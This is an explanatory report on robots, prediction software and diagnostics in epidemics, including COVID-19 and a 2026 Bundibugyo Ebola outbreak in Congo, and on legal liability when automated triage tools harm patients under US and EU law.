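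Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, has claimed that its nursing-support robot Nurabot can cut nurses' workload by up to 30%. Because the claim says "up to", 30% could be the result from the best shift on the best ward. Independent researchers could test this by timing the same nurses on the same wards with and without the robot, including the minutes they spend loading it, helping it through doors and lifts, and freeing it when it gets stuck.

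Even when robots make deliveries, some staff work can be hard to avoid. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot that takes infusions to as many as four departments per trip. It replaces much of the manual delivery, but staff still pack its boxes and enter each destination. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses had to assign the robot its tasks, and it sometimes needed several attempts. The nurses accepted a slow robot for ordinary items but were more cautious about medicines.

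Georgadarellis and colleagues also watched nurses for 53 hours in a large New England hospital. One nurse spent five to ten minutes looking for a small valve in a supply cupboard and never found it. A delivery robot would not have helped, because nobody could have told it where to go. The researchers conclude that robots currently suit background jobs best. In an epidemic, regular runs between the pharmacy, laboratory and ward entrance look like the most promising use, since staff can prepare the route in advance and the robot never enters a patient's room.

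### Light, collisions and skipped cleaning

UV-C can injure eyes and skin, so people normally have to leave the room before an unshielded machine starts. Motion sensors and door alarms reduce the risk. BETR-D recorded one accidental exposure across its nine hospitals. Herrera and colleagues had no safety problems in 439 runs, but the true rate could still be about one incident in 150 runs. A more basic problem is that staff cannot empty a ward for disinfection when there are patients in every bay, as there are in many wards during a surge.

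Moving robots can also hit people or get in their way. The New England observers found a full rubbish bag in a doorway, liquid spills, tangled cables and wireless signals that did not reach the corners of the emergency department. They also watched a patient set off for the toilet with a walking frame and ask for a wheelchair halfway. A robot that stops whenever something is in front of it will avoid most collisions, but in a narrow corridor it can then block a bed on its way to intensive care. Staff therefore need to be able to push it aside without a password or a call to the manufacturer.

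The least visible hazard is that staff may clean less because they expect the robot to finish the job. Cresswell and Sheikh warned that treating these robots as a cure-all could lead to deaths. In Taichung, the telephone and the remote control, which patients hold, had the most bacteria left after the light treatment. Hospitals can cheaply check whether such objects are being wiped by putting an invisible fluorescent mark on them and looking later to see if it is gone. A hospital that misses half its surfaces when cleaning would probably gain more from cleaning them than from buying a robot, which cost between $30,000 and $135,000 in 2020.

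## How do these tools cope with a disease they were not built for?

An ultraviolet lamp that a hospital bought to kill MRSA will also damage the genetic material of a new virus. Software that recognises illness adapts less easily, because it relies on patterns from earlier patients. During COVID-19, researchers built hundreds of prediction models, but few were fit to use. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, automated tests for one species of the virus missed another. People have provided nearly all of the care in that epidemic.

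### How a tool goes out of date

Dataset shift can come from the patients, the disease or the way doctors treat it. A hospital might train software to predict which pneumonia patients will need a ventilator. When an epidemic begins, the hospital cancels planned operations, so its remaining patients are sicker on average than those in the training data. With the new virus, as with COVID-19, comfortable breathing is no longer a good sign. Doctors then start giving a steroid early, and some patients whom the software rates as near-certain to need a ventilator recover without one. Each change makes the software's predictions less accurate because its calculations stay the same.

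Rule-based tools go out of date too. The one used by NHS 111 did not include loss of taste or smell as a COVID-19 symptom until late May 2020. But a missing symptom is much easier to spot in a question tree than among the thousands or billions of numbers inside a trained model.

### The same result at 1% and at 20%

A tool's results can change in meaning even if the disease stays the same. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. The chance that a positive result is right depends on it:

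*chance = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

The table applies this to 10,000 people and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Chance that a positive is right | Ill people among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 of 7,800 (2.6%) |
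| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 of 5,250 (9.5%) |

Early in an epidemic, most of the people this tool flags don't have the disease, but they will fill a hospital's isolation beds if it isolates everyone flagged. Later, missed infections become the bigger danger. At 50% prevalence, nearly one in ten of the people the tool clears is infected, and the hospital may put those patients on an ordinary ward.

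Infection rates have differed greatly between the groups checked for Ebola in Congo's epidemic. In one week of August, about 21% of laboratory samples tested positive, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). In the same week, screeners at borders and road checkpoints checked between 248,000 and 319,000 travellers a day, hardly any of whom can have had Ebola. A tool with 95% specificity would have wrongly flagged at least 12,000 of them every day.

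The screeners raised 28 alerts in six days, fewer than one per 50,000 checks. That is surprisingly few in a region where malaria makes fever common. Perhaps they recorded an alert only after a second, closer check, or perhaps many of the checks were cursory.

### When sensitivity collapses

A hospital that knows the prevalence can correct for it, for example by confirming positives with a second test when the disease is rare. Correcting for a change in the disease itself is much harder.

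Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 90% for the diseases it was built for but only 20% for a new one, with specificity at 95% and prevalence at 20% in both cases. Among 10,000 people, it would find 400 of the 2,000 who have the new disease and miss 1,600. It would also flag 400 healthy people, so only half of its positives would be correct. Total positives would fall from 2,200 to 800, which a manager could easily mistake for a shrinking epidemic. If sensitivity fell to 5%, the tool would flag ill and healthy people at the same rate, and its results would carry no information about who was ill.

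Lowering the tool's threshold to make it more sensitive may not help, because the new disease may not produce the signs that the tool measures. Staff can discover the failure only by using a different method to retest some of the people the tool has cleared. A small sample can be enough. Among 200 cleared people, staff would expect to find about 5 who were ill if the tool was working and about 35 if its sensitivity had fallen to 20%.

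### The COVID-19 prediction models

In 2020 many research teams tried to avoid the problem by building models for COVID-19 itself. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, first published in the *BMJ* in April 2020 and updated as new studies came out. The last update covered 606 attempts to build or test a model that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. The reviewers rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too few patients. A model with many inputs and little data can fit chance patterns in one hospital's records and then fail at another hospital.

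Wynants and colleagues also recorded each model's C index, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the bad outcome than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the studies at low risk of bias, scores were 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model and 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on new patients. These ranges cover different models, so the gap does not directly measure how much any one model deteriorated. Still, a hospital that chose a model by its published score would probably have found that it performed worse on its own patients.

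Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, examined 62 studies of models for reading chest scans and judged none of the models ready for clinical use. Several teams had taken their scans of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of scans of children aged one to five. Software trained on these could score well by telling children from adults, without learning to detect the disease.

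One simple fact about a patient often predicted the outcome as well as a model did. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults with COVID-19* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 published models on 411 patients at a London hospital. None was consistently more useful than blood oxygen on arrival for predicting deterioration, or than age for predicting death.

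The 4C Mortality Score was one of the better tools. Its developers built it from the records of about 35,000 patients in British hospitals and tested it on 22,000 more, and it needs only eight pieces of information. But they published it in September 2020, after the first wave. The patients were also unvaccinated, so a hospital that used the score unchanged in later years would probably have overestimated deaths. Any model built from an epidemic's own patients has this problem, because treatment and immunity change while the records accumulate.

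### Sepsis alerts as the pandemic arrived

When COVID-19 arrived, many hospitals in the United States were already using a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of alerts rose by 43% even though the 24 hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

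Part of that increase came from a change in which patients were in hospital. If a hospital has 1,000 patients and 90 of them trigger alerts, the share is 9%. If 350 people with planned operations then stay away, and none of them would have triggered an alert, the share rises to 90 out of 650, or 14%. The absence of healthier patients cannot explain the rest of the rise, or why the number of alerts also went up. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis.

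The study did not check which alerts were correct. Severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have been useful. But the study does show that unchanged software can create much more work for nurses at the start of an epidemic. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

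The model had not been very good before the pandemic either. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model caught 33% of those who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right. Hospitals had been using it widely without an independent test of this kind, so few had a reliable baseline for noticing a decline.

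### What validation involves now

Testing has improved since then. In 2022 Epic revised its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a checklist of 27 items to report, so that readers can see which patients a model was developed on and how well it works in different groups. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance that lets a manufacturer get certain changes to an AI device approved in advance, along with its plan for testing them. A company could therefore get a retraining plan approved before an epidemic and avoid a new application during one.

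Researchers have also come to doubt that one successful test is enough to validate a model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that performance varies so much between places and over time that models need repeated local checks.

Checking a tool locally requires many patients, however. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 people who truly have the disease. At 20% prevalence it would have to test about 700 people to find them, and at 1% almost 14,000. A hospital at the start of an outbreak lacks both the patients and the staff to do this, so health services would have to pool their records. Even then, they would need a reliable test to establish who really had the disease.

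Large language models are easier to update than models that need thousands of records, because a clinic can add a new case definition to the instructions on the day WHO publishes it. But the clinic still has to check whether the advice improved, and the same shortage of confirmed patients makes that hard.

### Congo's 2026 epidemic

On 15 May 2026, Congo declared an Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola epidemics. No vaccine or treatment is approved for Bundibugyo. By 2 December, the outbreak had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It has grown faster than any other Ebola outbreak and killed more people than any other in Congo, Kitsa Musayi reported for the Associated Press in *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as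 health workers endure attacks* (2026).

Health workers were among the first people infected. By 19 June, 75 had caught the disease and 17 had died, according to Xinhua's *DRC ebola outbreak infects 75 medics since May, WHO says* (2026). WHO's count for 23 August was 155 infections and 45 deaths. Confirmed cases have more than doubled since, so the health-worker total is probably higher now. Health workers' share of confirmed cases fell from about 8% in June to 3% in August, similar to the fall in West Africa in 2014. WHO has not established what caused the decline.

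### Automated tests for the wrong species

Early samples from the east of the country tested negative because the tests there detected only Ebola virus, the species once called Zaire. These laboratory tests had the same collapse in sensitivity as the software described above.

A PCR test copies a stretch of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Copying starts only where short synthetic strands, called primers, match the virus. The genetic sequences of Bundibugyo virus and Ebola virus differ by more than 30%, so primers made for one may not attach to the other. A patient with a lot of Bundibugyo virus in their blood can then test negative even if the technician runs the test correctly.

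Congo already had GeneXpert machines, which automate the whole process once a technician puts the sample into a sealed cartridge containing all the chemicals. This makes the test easy to run in a small hospital, but it also means that a laboratory cannot add different primers. The existing Ebola cartridges contained primers for Ebola virus only, so the machines could not detect the virus in this outbreak without a new cartridge from the manufacturer. A reference laboratory with less automation can change its primers or read the virus's genetic sequence directly. Health authorities had to send samples more than 2,000 kilometres to such a laboratory in Kinshasa to identify the virus.

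When Bundibugyo virus first appeared, in Uganda in 2007, the first samples also tested negative in PCR tests for the species then known. Towner, Sealy and colleagues (2008), who identified the virus, pointed out in *Newly Discovered Ebola Virus Associated with Hemorrhagic Fever Outbreak in Uganda* that future tests would have to account for how different it was. Eighteen years later, MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) still found a "critical diagnostic blind spot". Manufacturers have little reason to make a test for a virus that had caused only two known outbreaks, so developing one probably needs public money.

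The tests were one of several causes of delay. In Mongabay's *People kept dying* (2026), Macky Mbavugha of the International Rescue Committee says that cuts in American aid had weakened disease surveillance and emergency response. An understaffed surveillance team will be slower to question a run of negative results when patients keep dying.

After the declaration, laboratories began using a portable device called RadiOne that gives a result in under an hour. WHO's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response* describes four technicians in the mining town of Mongbwalu who learned to run it after a short training. The two laboratories there and in Bunia, the provincial capital, went from 30 tests a day to 80. WHO helped support the rollout, and its account gives no figures for the device's accuracy. But testing locally is clearly faster than flying samples to Kinshasa, which was the alternative.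 A quick negative result also lets a malaria patient leave the isolation ward sooner, reducing the risk of catching Ebola there.

By late August, Congo had 22 laboratories that could test more than 3,000 samples a day but were receiving about 490, so machines were no longer the main constraint. MSF Access argues that trained staff, sample transport and fast delivery of results matter as much as the tests, and the unused capacity supports this.

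On 27 August, Congo also began giving health workers Ervebo, a vaccine made for a different virus species, Ebola virus. WHO acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo virus, and advised running a trial alongside the wider use. This is a reasonable way to use any tool made for another disease in an emergency, including software, because people may benefit early while researchers find out whether it works.

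### What computers did and what people did

Software in this epidemic has mostly handled information. WHO describes the results in more detail than the systems used, so the middle column of the table shows the most that computers and machines are likely to have done.

| Work | Computers and machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting signs of spread abroad | Gathering news and other reports | Checking 76 signals in 23 countries and territories |
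| Handling alerts within Congo | Logging and counting 1,067 to 1,904 a day | Visiting and investigating |
| Testing | Detecting the virus in a sample | Taking, moving and loading samples |
| Case records | Storing and charting data | Interviewing, entering, reconciling |
| Situation reports | Calculating trends | Judging whether a trend is real |
| Planning | Mapping cases against areas of fighting | Deciding where to send teams |
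| Treatment, burials, contact tracing | Little or nothing reported | Nearly all of it |

Most signals in the search for cases abroad were false alarms, as expected from the prevalence table. Of the 76 signals between 18 May and 28 August, WHO and national authorities ruled out 70 and confirmed six, or about one in 13. That is a good rate for such a search, since missing an exported case would do far more harm than checking a rumour, but each check took up officials' time and often a laboratory's.

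Alerts inside Congo required much more work. Over a week in August there were at least 13 alerts for every new confirmed case. Teams investigated between 75% and 92% of them, depending on the day, but only 67% in Ituri, the worst-affected province. Better software could put the most worrying alerts first, but it would not get the rest investigated if teams have no vehicle or cannot travel safely.

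Outside the government and WHO, Global.health (2026) has built a public database of individual cases from official and unofficial sources. Such databases let researchers follow the epidemic nearly in real time, but they contain the same errors as the reports they draw on. In Bunia, confirmed cases fell by 7% between two three-week periods in July and August while deaths rose by 30%. WHO warned that a pattern like this may reflect missed cases or late reports instead of a real decline. WHO also had 250 deaths in Ituri at that point that nobody had yet assigned to a district. A forecasting program that treated the case counts as accurate would have predicted an improvement for Bunia, and a person had to notice that the rise in deaths did not fit the fall in cases.

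The clearest uses of AI were in planning. Richard Hatchett, who heads the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a funder of vaccine research, told Semafor that AI tools were showing where cases were occurring and "how that maps to different conflict areas". This could keep contact tracers away from armed groups. In March 2026, two months before the declaration, WHO's African office had announced an AI early-warning system with a chatbot that answers health officials' questions about the data but has no role in treating patients. Such a system depends on the reports it receives, so false negative tests would have lowered the risk it calculated.

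### No robots, triage AI or chatbots in care

No public account of the response up to early December 2026 appears to describe a robot working in a treatment centre, an AI system triaging patients, or a chatbot advising them. Small pilots often go unreported, and some clinicians have presumably consulted a chatbot on their own phones. But any tool that relieved staff on a large scale would very likely have made the news. The robots that engineers designed for Ebola wards after 2014 seem not to have been used in the largest epidemic since.

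By late August, WHO had delivered supplies including 78,000 hooded coveralls, 5.5 million examination gloves, 10,000 infrared thermometers and 261 hospital beds, which gives an idea of what treatment centres needed.

Symptom-based triage would have struggled with this disease. Marie Roseline Belizaire, a WHO emergency director, told reporters in June that about 90% of patients had no bleeding at first. The early signs are fever, tiredness, muscle pain, headache and sore throat, which also fit malaria. Suppose 1,000 people with a fever go to clinics in Ituri and 20 of them have Ebola. A tool that screens for bleeding would find about two of them and leave the other 18 among the malaria patients. Flagging every fever would find all 20, but would also flag 980 people who don't have Ebola.

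Asking patients whether they have been in contact with a sick person or attended a funeral would separate the two groups better, but only if they answer truthfully. Patients who fear being taken to a treatment centre have a reason not to. An LLM that asked more skilful questions would face the same difficulty. For now, only a blood test can reliably distinguish the diseases, and it requires someone to draw the blood.

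Automated calls, which South Korea used to follow up contacts, would probably reach mostly the same people whom tracers already find. On 26 August, tracers saw 22,091 of the 26,850 contacts they had to check. WHO's reasons for the missed contacts include poor mobile coverage, displacement and fear, as well as insecurity and lack of transport. In the eight weeks before December, tracers were still reaching only 79% to 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Automated calls might free tracers to look for the others, and this would be worth a trial in a town with good coverage, such as Bunia.

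### Conflict, late pay and deaths outside treatment centres

*Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by Africa CDC, WHO and other agencies, reports more than 80 attacks on health care by mid-November. One armed attack on the locality of Cantine-Aloya killed 66 civilians, including three health workers. Tracers lost touch with more than 1,000 contacts, and three people with confirmed Ebola went missing. In October, attackers killed a nurse who was responding to an alert (ABC News, *Attackers kill nurse, severely injure health worker responding to Ebola case*, 2026). Software that produces alerts faster would send more people on journeys like this one. Maps of the fighting can help them avoid some of the danger, but not unexpected attacks.

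Some of the violence comes from distrust. In UN News' *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines* (2026), WHO's head calls mistrust a "major barrier" to the response. On 29 November, young people in Beni chased the vehicles of visiting Ebola workers and then stoned a health centre that did not treat Ebola patients. Witnesses saw flames there, and one woman told Kitsa Musayi she had hidden under a bed in the centre with her sister's newborn. A talking robot probably would not have calmed that crowd, and it could have made the rumours worse.

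The response has relied on local people for this work. It has trained and supplied more than 17,000 community health workers and 46,000 other community members, and teams now bury almost 90% of the registered dead safely. Africa CDC and its partners report that most of the early centres of the epidemic, including Mongbwalu, are under control. They had an incentive to present their own work favourably, but the case counts support their claim. In Mongbwalu, confirmed cases fell from 223 to 50 between two three-week periods in the summer.

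Late pay has been another obstacle. Response workers went on strike over it in August, according to ABC News' *WHO chief says Ebola outbreak is outpacing response* (2026), and in November the joint statement still warned that delays caused tension and slowed the work. Simple software can shorten these delays. During the West African epidemic, Sierra Leone began paying its Ebola workers through their mobile phones, and the average wait for pay fell from more than a month to about a week, according to Bangura's *Saving Money, Saving Lives* (2016). Paying nurses on time may keep more of them at work than any robot now available, but mobile payment would work less well where the network is poor, and no payment system can transfer money that a government or donor has not provided.

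The strongest reason to doubt that machines on the wards would have changed much is that most people died elsewhere. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November happened outside Ebola treatment centres, so a robot nurse could at best have helped the other 268 patients. Many of those who died outside had stayed at home and treated themselves, or had gone to traditional healers. Nationally, there was room for more patients, as only 65% of treatment beds were occupied in late August, although some centres in Ituri were full and Haut-Uélé province had no standard treatment centre.

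Some of the 452 died in ordinary clinics and hospitals, which WHO also counts as community deaths. A one-hour test that detects the right species could have helped those patients by getting them to a treatment centre earlier. They would still have needed an ambulance, and several provinces did not have enough of them in August.

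## Who is liable when an automated tool harms a patient in an emergency?

Any triage tool will miss some seriously ill patients, and in an epidemic some of them will die at home. Whether their families can get compensation depends heavily on the country. American law can protect everyone involved from lawsuits if the tool has the right regulatory status. In the European Union, rules that take effect in December 2026 will make developers liable for defective software even if they were not careless. In England, the state pays for negligence by NHS staff, but the family still has to prove the negligence.

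### One death and three possible defendants

England's coronavirus script would have kept a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, a cough and a fever at home. Suppose that in a declared emergency she uses a triage tool that her local hospital has licensed from a software company and put on its website. The tool does not ask about other illnesses and advises her to stay at home. A hotline nurse reads a summary of her answers, agrees with the advice and does not call her. Six days later she dies of the epidemic disease.

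Under ordinary American law, her family could bring malpractice claims against the nurse and the hospital, and a product liability claim against the company:

| Defendant | What the family must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | A reasonably careful nurse would have rung her or sent her to hospital, and this would probably have saved her | The court compares the nurse with others working in a surge |
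| Hospital | Its nurse was negligent, or it was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the tool, and this caused the death | Nobody has settled what a careful hospital should check when a disease is new |
| Developer | The tool had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the death | American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product |

In many states, the family would also have to show that a safer design was practical. That should be easy here, because the company only had to add a question about other illnesses. But the company can argue that a professional made the final decision. The nurse can reply that the hospital expected her to check hundreds of summaries in a shift, none of which mentioned diabetes.

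Causation may be the hardest thing to prove against any of the three. Suppose that among patients like her, 35 in 100 die if they stay at home and 20 in 100 die if they go to hospital at once. Hospital was clearly the better choice, but the defence can argue that 20 of the 35 who die at home would have died in hospital too. The chance that the advice killed her is then 15 in 35, or 43%, and civil courts generally require more than 50%. If hospital care cut deaths to 15 in 100, the chance would be 20 in 35, or 57%.

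Many American states avoid this all-or-nothing result by compensating families for a lost chance of survival. England's highest court refused to award such compensation in a case about a delayed cancer diagnosis. Early in an epidemic, neither side in a lawsuit will have reliable death rates to support its case.

### Immunity under the PREP Act

In the United States, these claims might never reach a jury. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary issue a declaration about a particular disease. While the declaration is in force, a "covered person" is immune from claims for losses related to the use of a "covered countermeasure". The U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures* defines these terms broadly, with losses including death, emotional injury, fear of injury and business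 interruption.

All three defendants could be covered persons. The nurse would qualify as a licensed professional if state law authorises her to administer the countermeasure. The hospital would probably be a "program planner", which includes private organisations that run a programme or provide a place for it. The company is a manufacturer, which also includes anyone who licenses a component or intellectual property used in the product. If the tool runs on an LLM, the model's supplier could therefore be immune too.

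According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in its *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), the Act bars, for example, a claim that a health worker negligently prescribed the wrong dose. HHS also applies the Act's immunity to contract claims, but courts can still issue injunctions and regulators can still take enforcement action, according to BCLP's *Immunity from liability under the US PREP Act for medical countermeasures*.

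The extent of protection depends on the declaration. The COVID-19 declaration runs until the end of 2029, although the public health emergency ended in May 2023, according to HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024). It covers devices that diagnose or treat the disease. An amendment published in June 2020 (Federal Register, 2020) added products that limit the harm the disease might otherwise cause, which is broad enough to include triage software.

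A declaration in May 2026 was much narrower. HHS issued it after Andes virus, a hantavirus that can spread between people, broke out on the cruise ship Hondius. It covered only people who might have been exposed on the ship and their close contacts, and only products supplied under an investigational new drug application. Those applications are for drugs and biological products, so triage software could not have qualified. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a declaration in the next epidemic will cover its software.

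### How the FDA treats advice to patients and to clinicians

A triage tool can be a covered countermeasure only if it is a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers as a device. The tool on the hospital's website would therefore be a device.

Software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions:

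- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The FDA considers software unable to meet the last condition when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to check. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias. Software that lists treatment options for pneumonia from published guidelines can be exempt from device regulation. But a sepsis alert is a device, and so is software that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should move to a specialist centre. By the same reasoning, a program that tells a nurse which callers need an ambulance would be a device.

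The 2026 guidance relaxes one rule by stating that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The guidance is not binding, so a court could read the underlying statute differently.

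### Clearance, emergency authorisation and the tools that have neither

A device with a suitable purpose qualifies as a countermeasure only if it also has FDA approval or clearance, an exemption that allows its use in a study, or an emergency use authorisation (EUA).

An emergency use authorisation (EUA) allows a company to supply an unapproved product when there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency, or a significant potential for one, justifies such authorisations. The FDA can then authorise a product on less evidence than it normally requires. In 2020 it authorised CLEWICU, software from CLEW Medical that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is likely to develop respiratory failure or dangerously unstable circulation. It cleared a version of CLEWICU for ordinary use in 2021.

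This process suits a product that changes little. In its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), the FDA tells companies to contact it before they change an authorised device, and some changes need a new authorisation. An American company that changed its triage software as often as NHS Pathways did in 2020 could have spent much of the emergency waiting for the FDA to reply.

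The COVID-19 authorisations for devices end on 26 December 2026. If the FDA has accepted a company's application for ordinary marketing by then, it does not intend to object if the company keeps distributing its device while the FDA decides. But the device will be neither cleared nor authorised during that time, so its immunity under the PREP Act appears to lapse.

Many low-risk health apps are in a similar position all the time. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements against some types of software, but that doesn't mean it has cleared them. A company that relies on this policy avoids a review but probably gives up immunity. HHS lawyers argued in 2020 that people keep their immunity if they reasonably believed a product was covered, but this would do more for a hospital that the company had misled than for the company itself.

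Applying these rules to the tools discussed so far gives some odd results:

| Tool used for COVID-19 | Medical device? | Likely to have immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage chatbot for patients, never reviewed by the FDA | Yes | No |
| The same chatbot with clearance or an EUA | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical decision support that meets the FDA's four conditions | No | No |
| Swabbing robot with clearance or an EUA | Yes | Yes |
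| Telepresence robot | Depends on its medical functions | Only if it is a device with clearance or an EUA |
| Cart that delivers meals | No | No |

A patient may have no one to sue if a swabbing robot injures their nose, although a visitor can bring an ordinary claim against the hospital if a meal cart runs over their foot.

Immunity also depends on the link between the tool and the death. If the nurse had ignored the tool, phoned the woman and misjudged her breathing, the family could argue that this was ordinary bad care and that the Act did not apply. If the defendants were rationing something, they could respond that HHS extends immunity to some decisions to withhold a scarce countermeasure from one person so that another can have it. HHS gives the example of two people who want the last dose of a vaccine. A ventilator could count as a scarce countermeasure, but a nurse's time could not,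 because it is not a product.

### Wilful misconduct and the compensation fund

If the tool does qualify, the family can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Under the U.S. Code, the act must be done "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious risk that makes harm highly likely to outweigh benefit. Failing to ask about diabetes clearly doesn't meet this definition. Even a company that knew its tool missed a quarter of the worst cases could argue that it was trying to relieve hospitals and thought the tool did more good than harm.

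The company has a further defence if federal device law regulates what it did. In that case, the act cannot count as wilful misconduct unless the government has already taken enforcement action that ended in a penalty, a recall or a similar remedy. Without such action, the family may be unable to win.

The family's complaint must also describe in detail each act of misconduct by each defendant. A doctor who did not treat the woman must swear that use of the countermeasure caused her death. The family cannot demand the company's internal documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss, so in practice they have to describe what the company's engineers knew before they can get the engineers' emails.

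The alternative is the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, a federal fund for people who die or suffer serious physical injury as a direct result of a countermeasure. HHS explains that the law requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of that direct link. This requirement suits injuries such as liver damage from a drug, but the woman died of an infection after the tool failed to send her for treatment. The fund would probably reject the claim, leaving the family with neither a lawsuit nor compensation.

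### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

A European family will soon have a much better chance of winning compensation from the developer. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI, as Inside Privacy explains. It has no general exemption for emergencies.

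The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text), according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Tools already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The family must still prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death. A missed case alone does not prove a defect, because every triage tool misses some people even when it works as designed. The court must decide whether the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Failing to ask about diabetes looks like a defect if doctors already knew that diabetes made the disease more dangerous.

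Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in a form people can understand, which may mean preparing an explanation as well as handing over files. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government accepts that this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

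The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not disclose what the court orders, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If a product is complex and the family faces excessive difficulty in proving that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court presumes the point once the family shows that it was likely. This could matter a lot with an LLM, since even its developer may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

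In a new epidemic, a manufacturer's best defence may be that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, which the directive generally accepts as an excuse. In the first weeks of COVID-19, a company could have argued that nobody knew patients might have dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless. That argument would have weakened as doctors published reports, because a company that can still update its software has a chance to fix the defect. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, while Germany will generally allow it, so the same death could lead to compensation only in Finland.

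Reed Smith found in August 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, and that Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a family in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue under the old law for now. In every country, claims against the nurse and the hospital will still depend on national law and usually require proof of fault.

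### Triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It classes AI systems that sort emergency calls or carry out "emergency healthcare patient triage" as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test accuracy, design for human oversight and build in automatic logging. The Act does not generally treat a fixed set of rules written entirely by people as AI, so a script like the one England used in 2020 would probably fall outside it. The liability directive covers both AI and fixed-rule software.

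Developers normally have to complete a formal assessment before they put a high-risk system on the market. The Act lets a national authority waive this requirement for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health, while the assessment continues. Civil-protection authorities that face a specific and imminent threat to life can start using a system before they have permission, as long as they request it without undue delay. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard its outputs. Systems that are also medical devices follow the emergency exceptions in device law instead. None of these exceptions takes away a patient's right to compensation, which is the main difference from the PREP Act.

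The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*).

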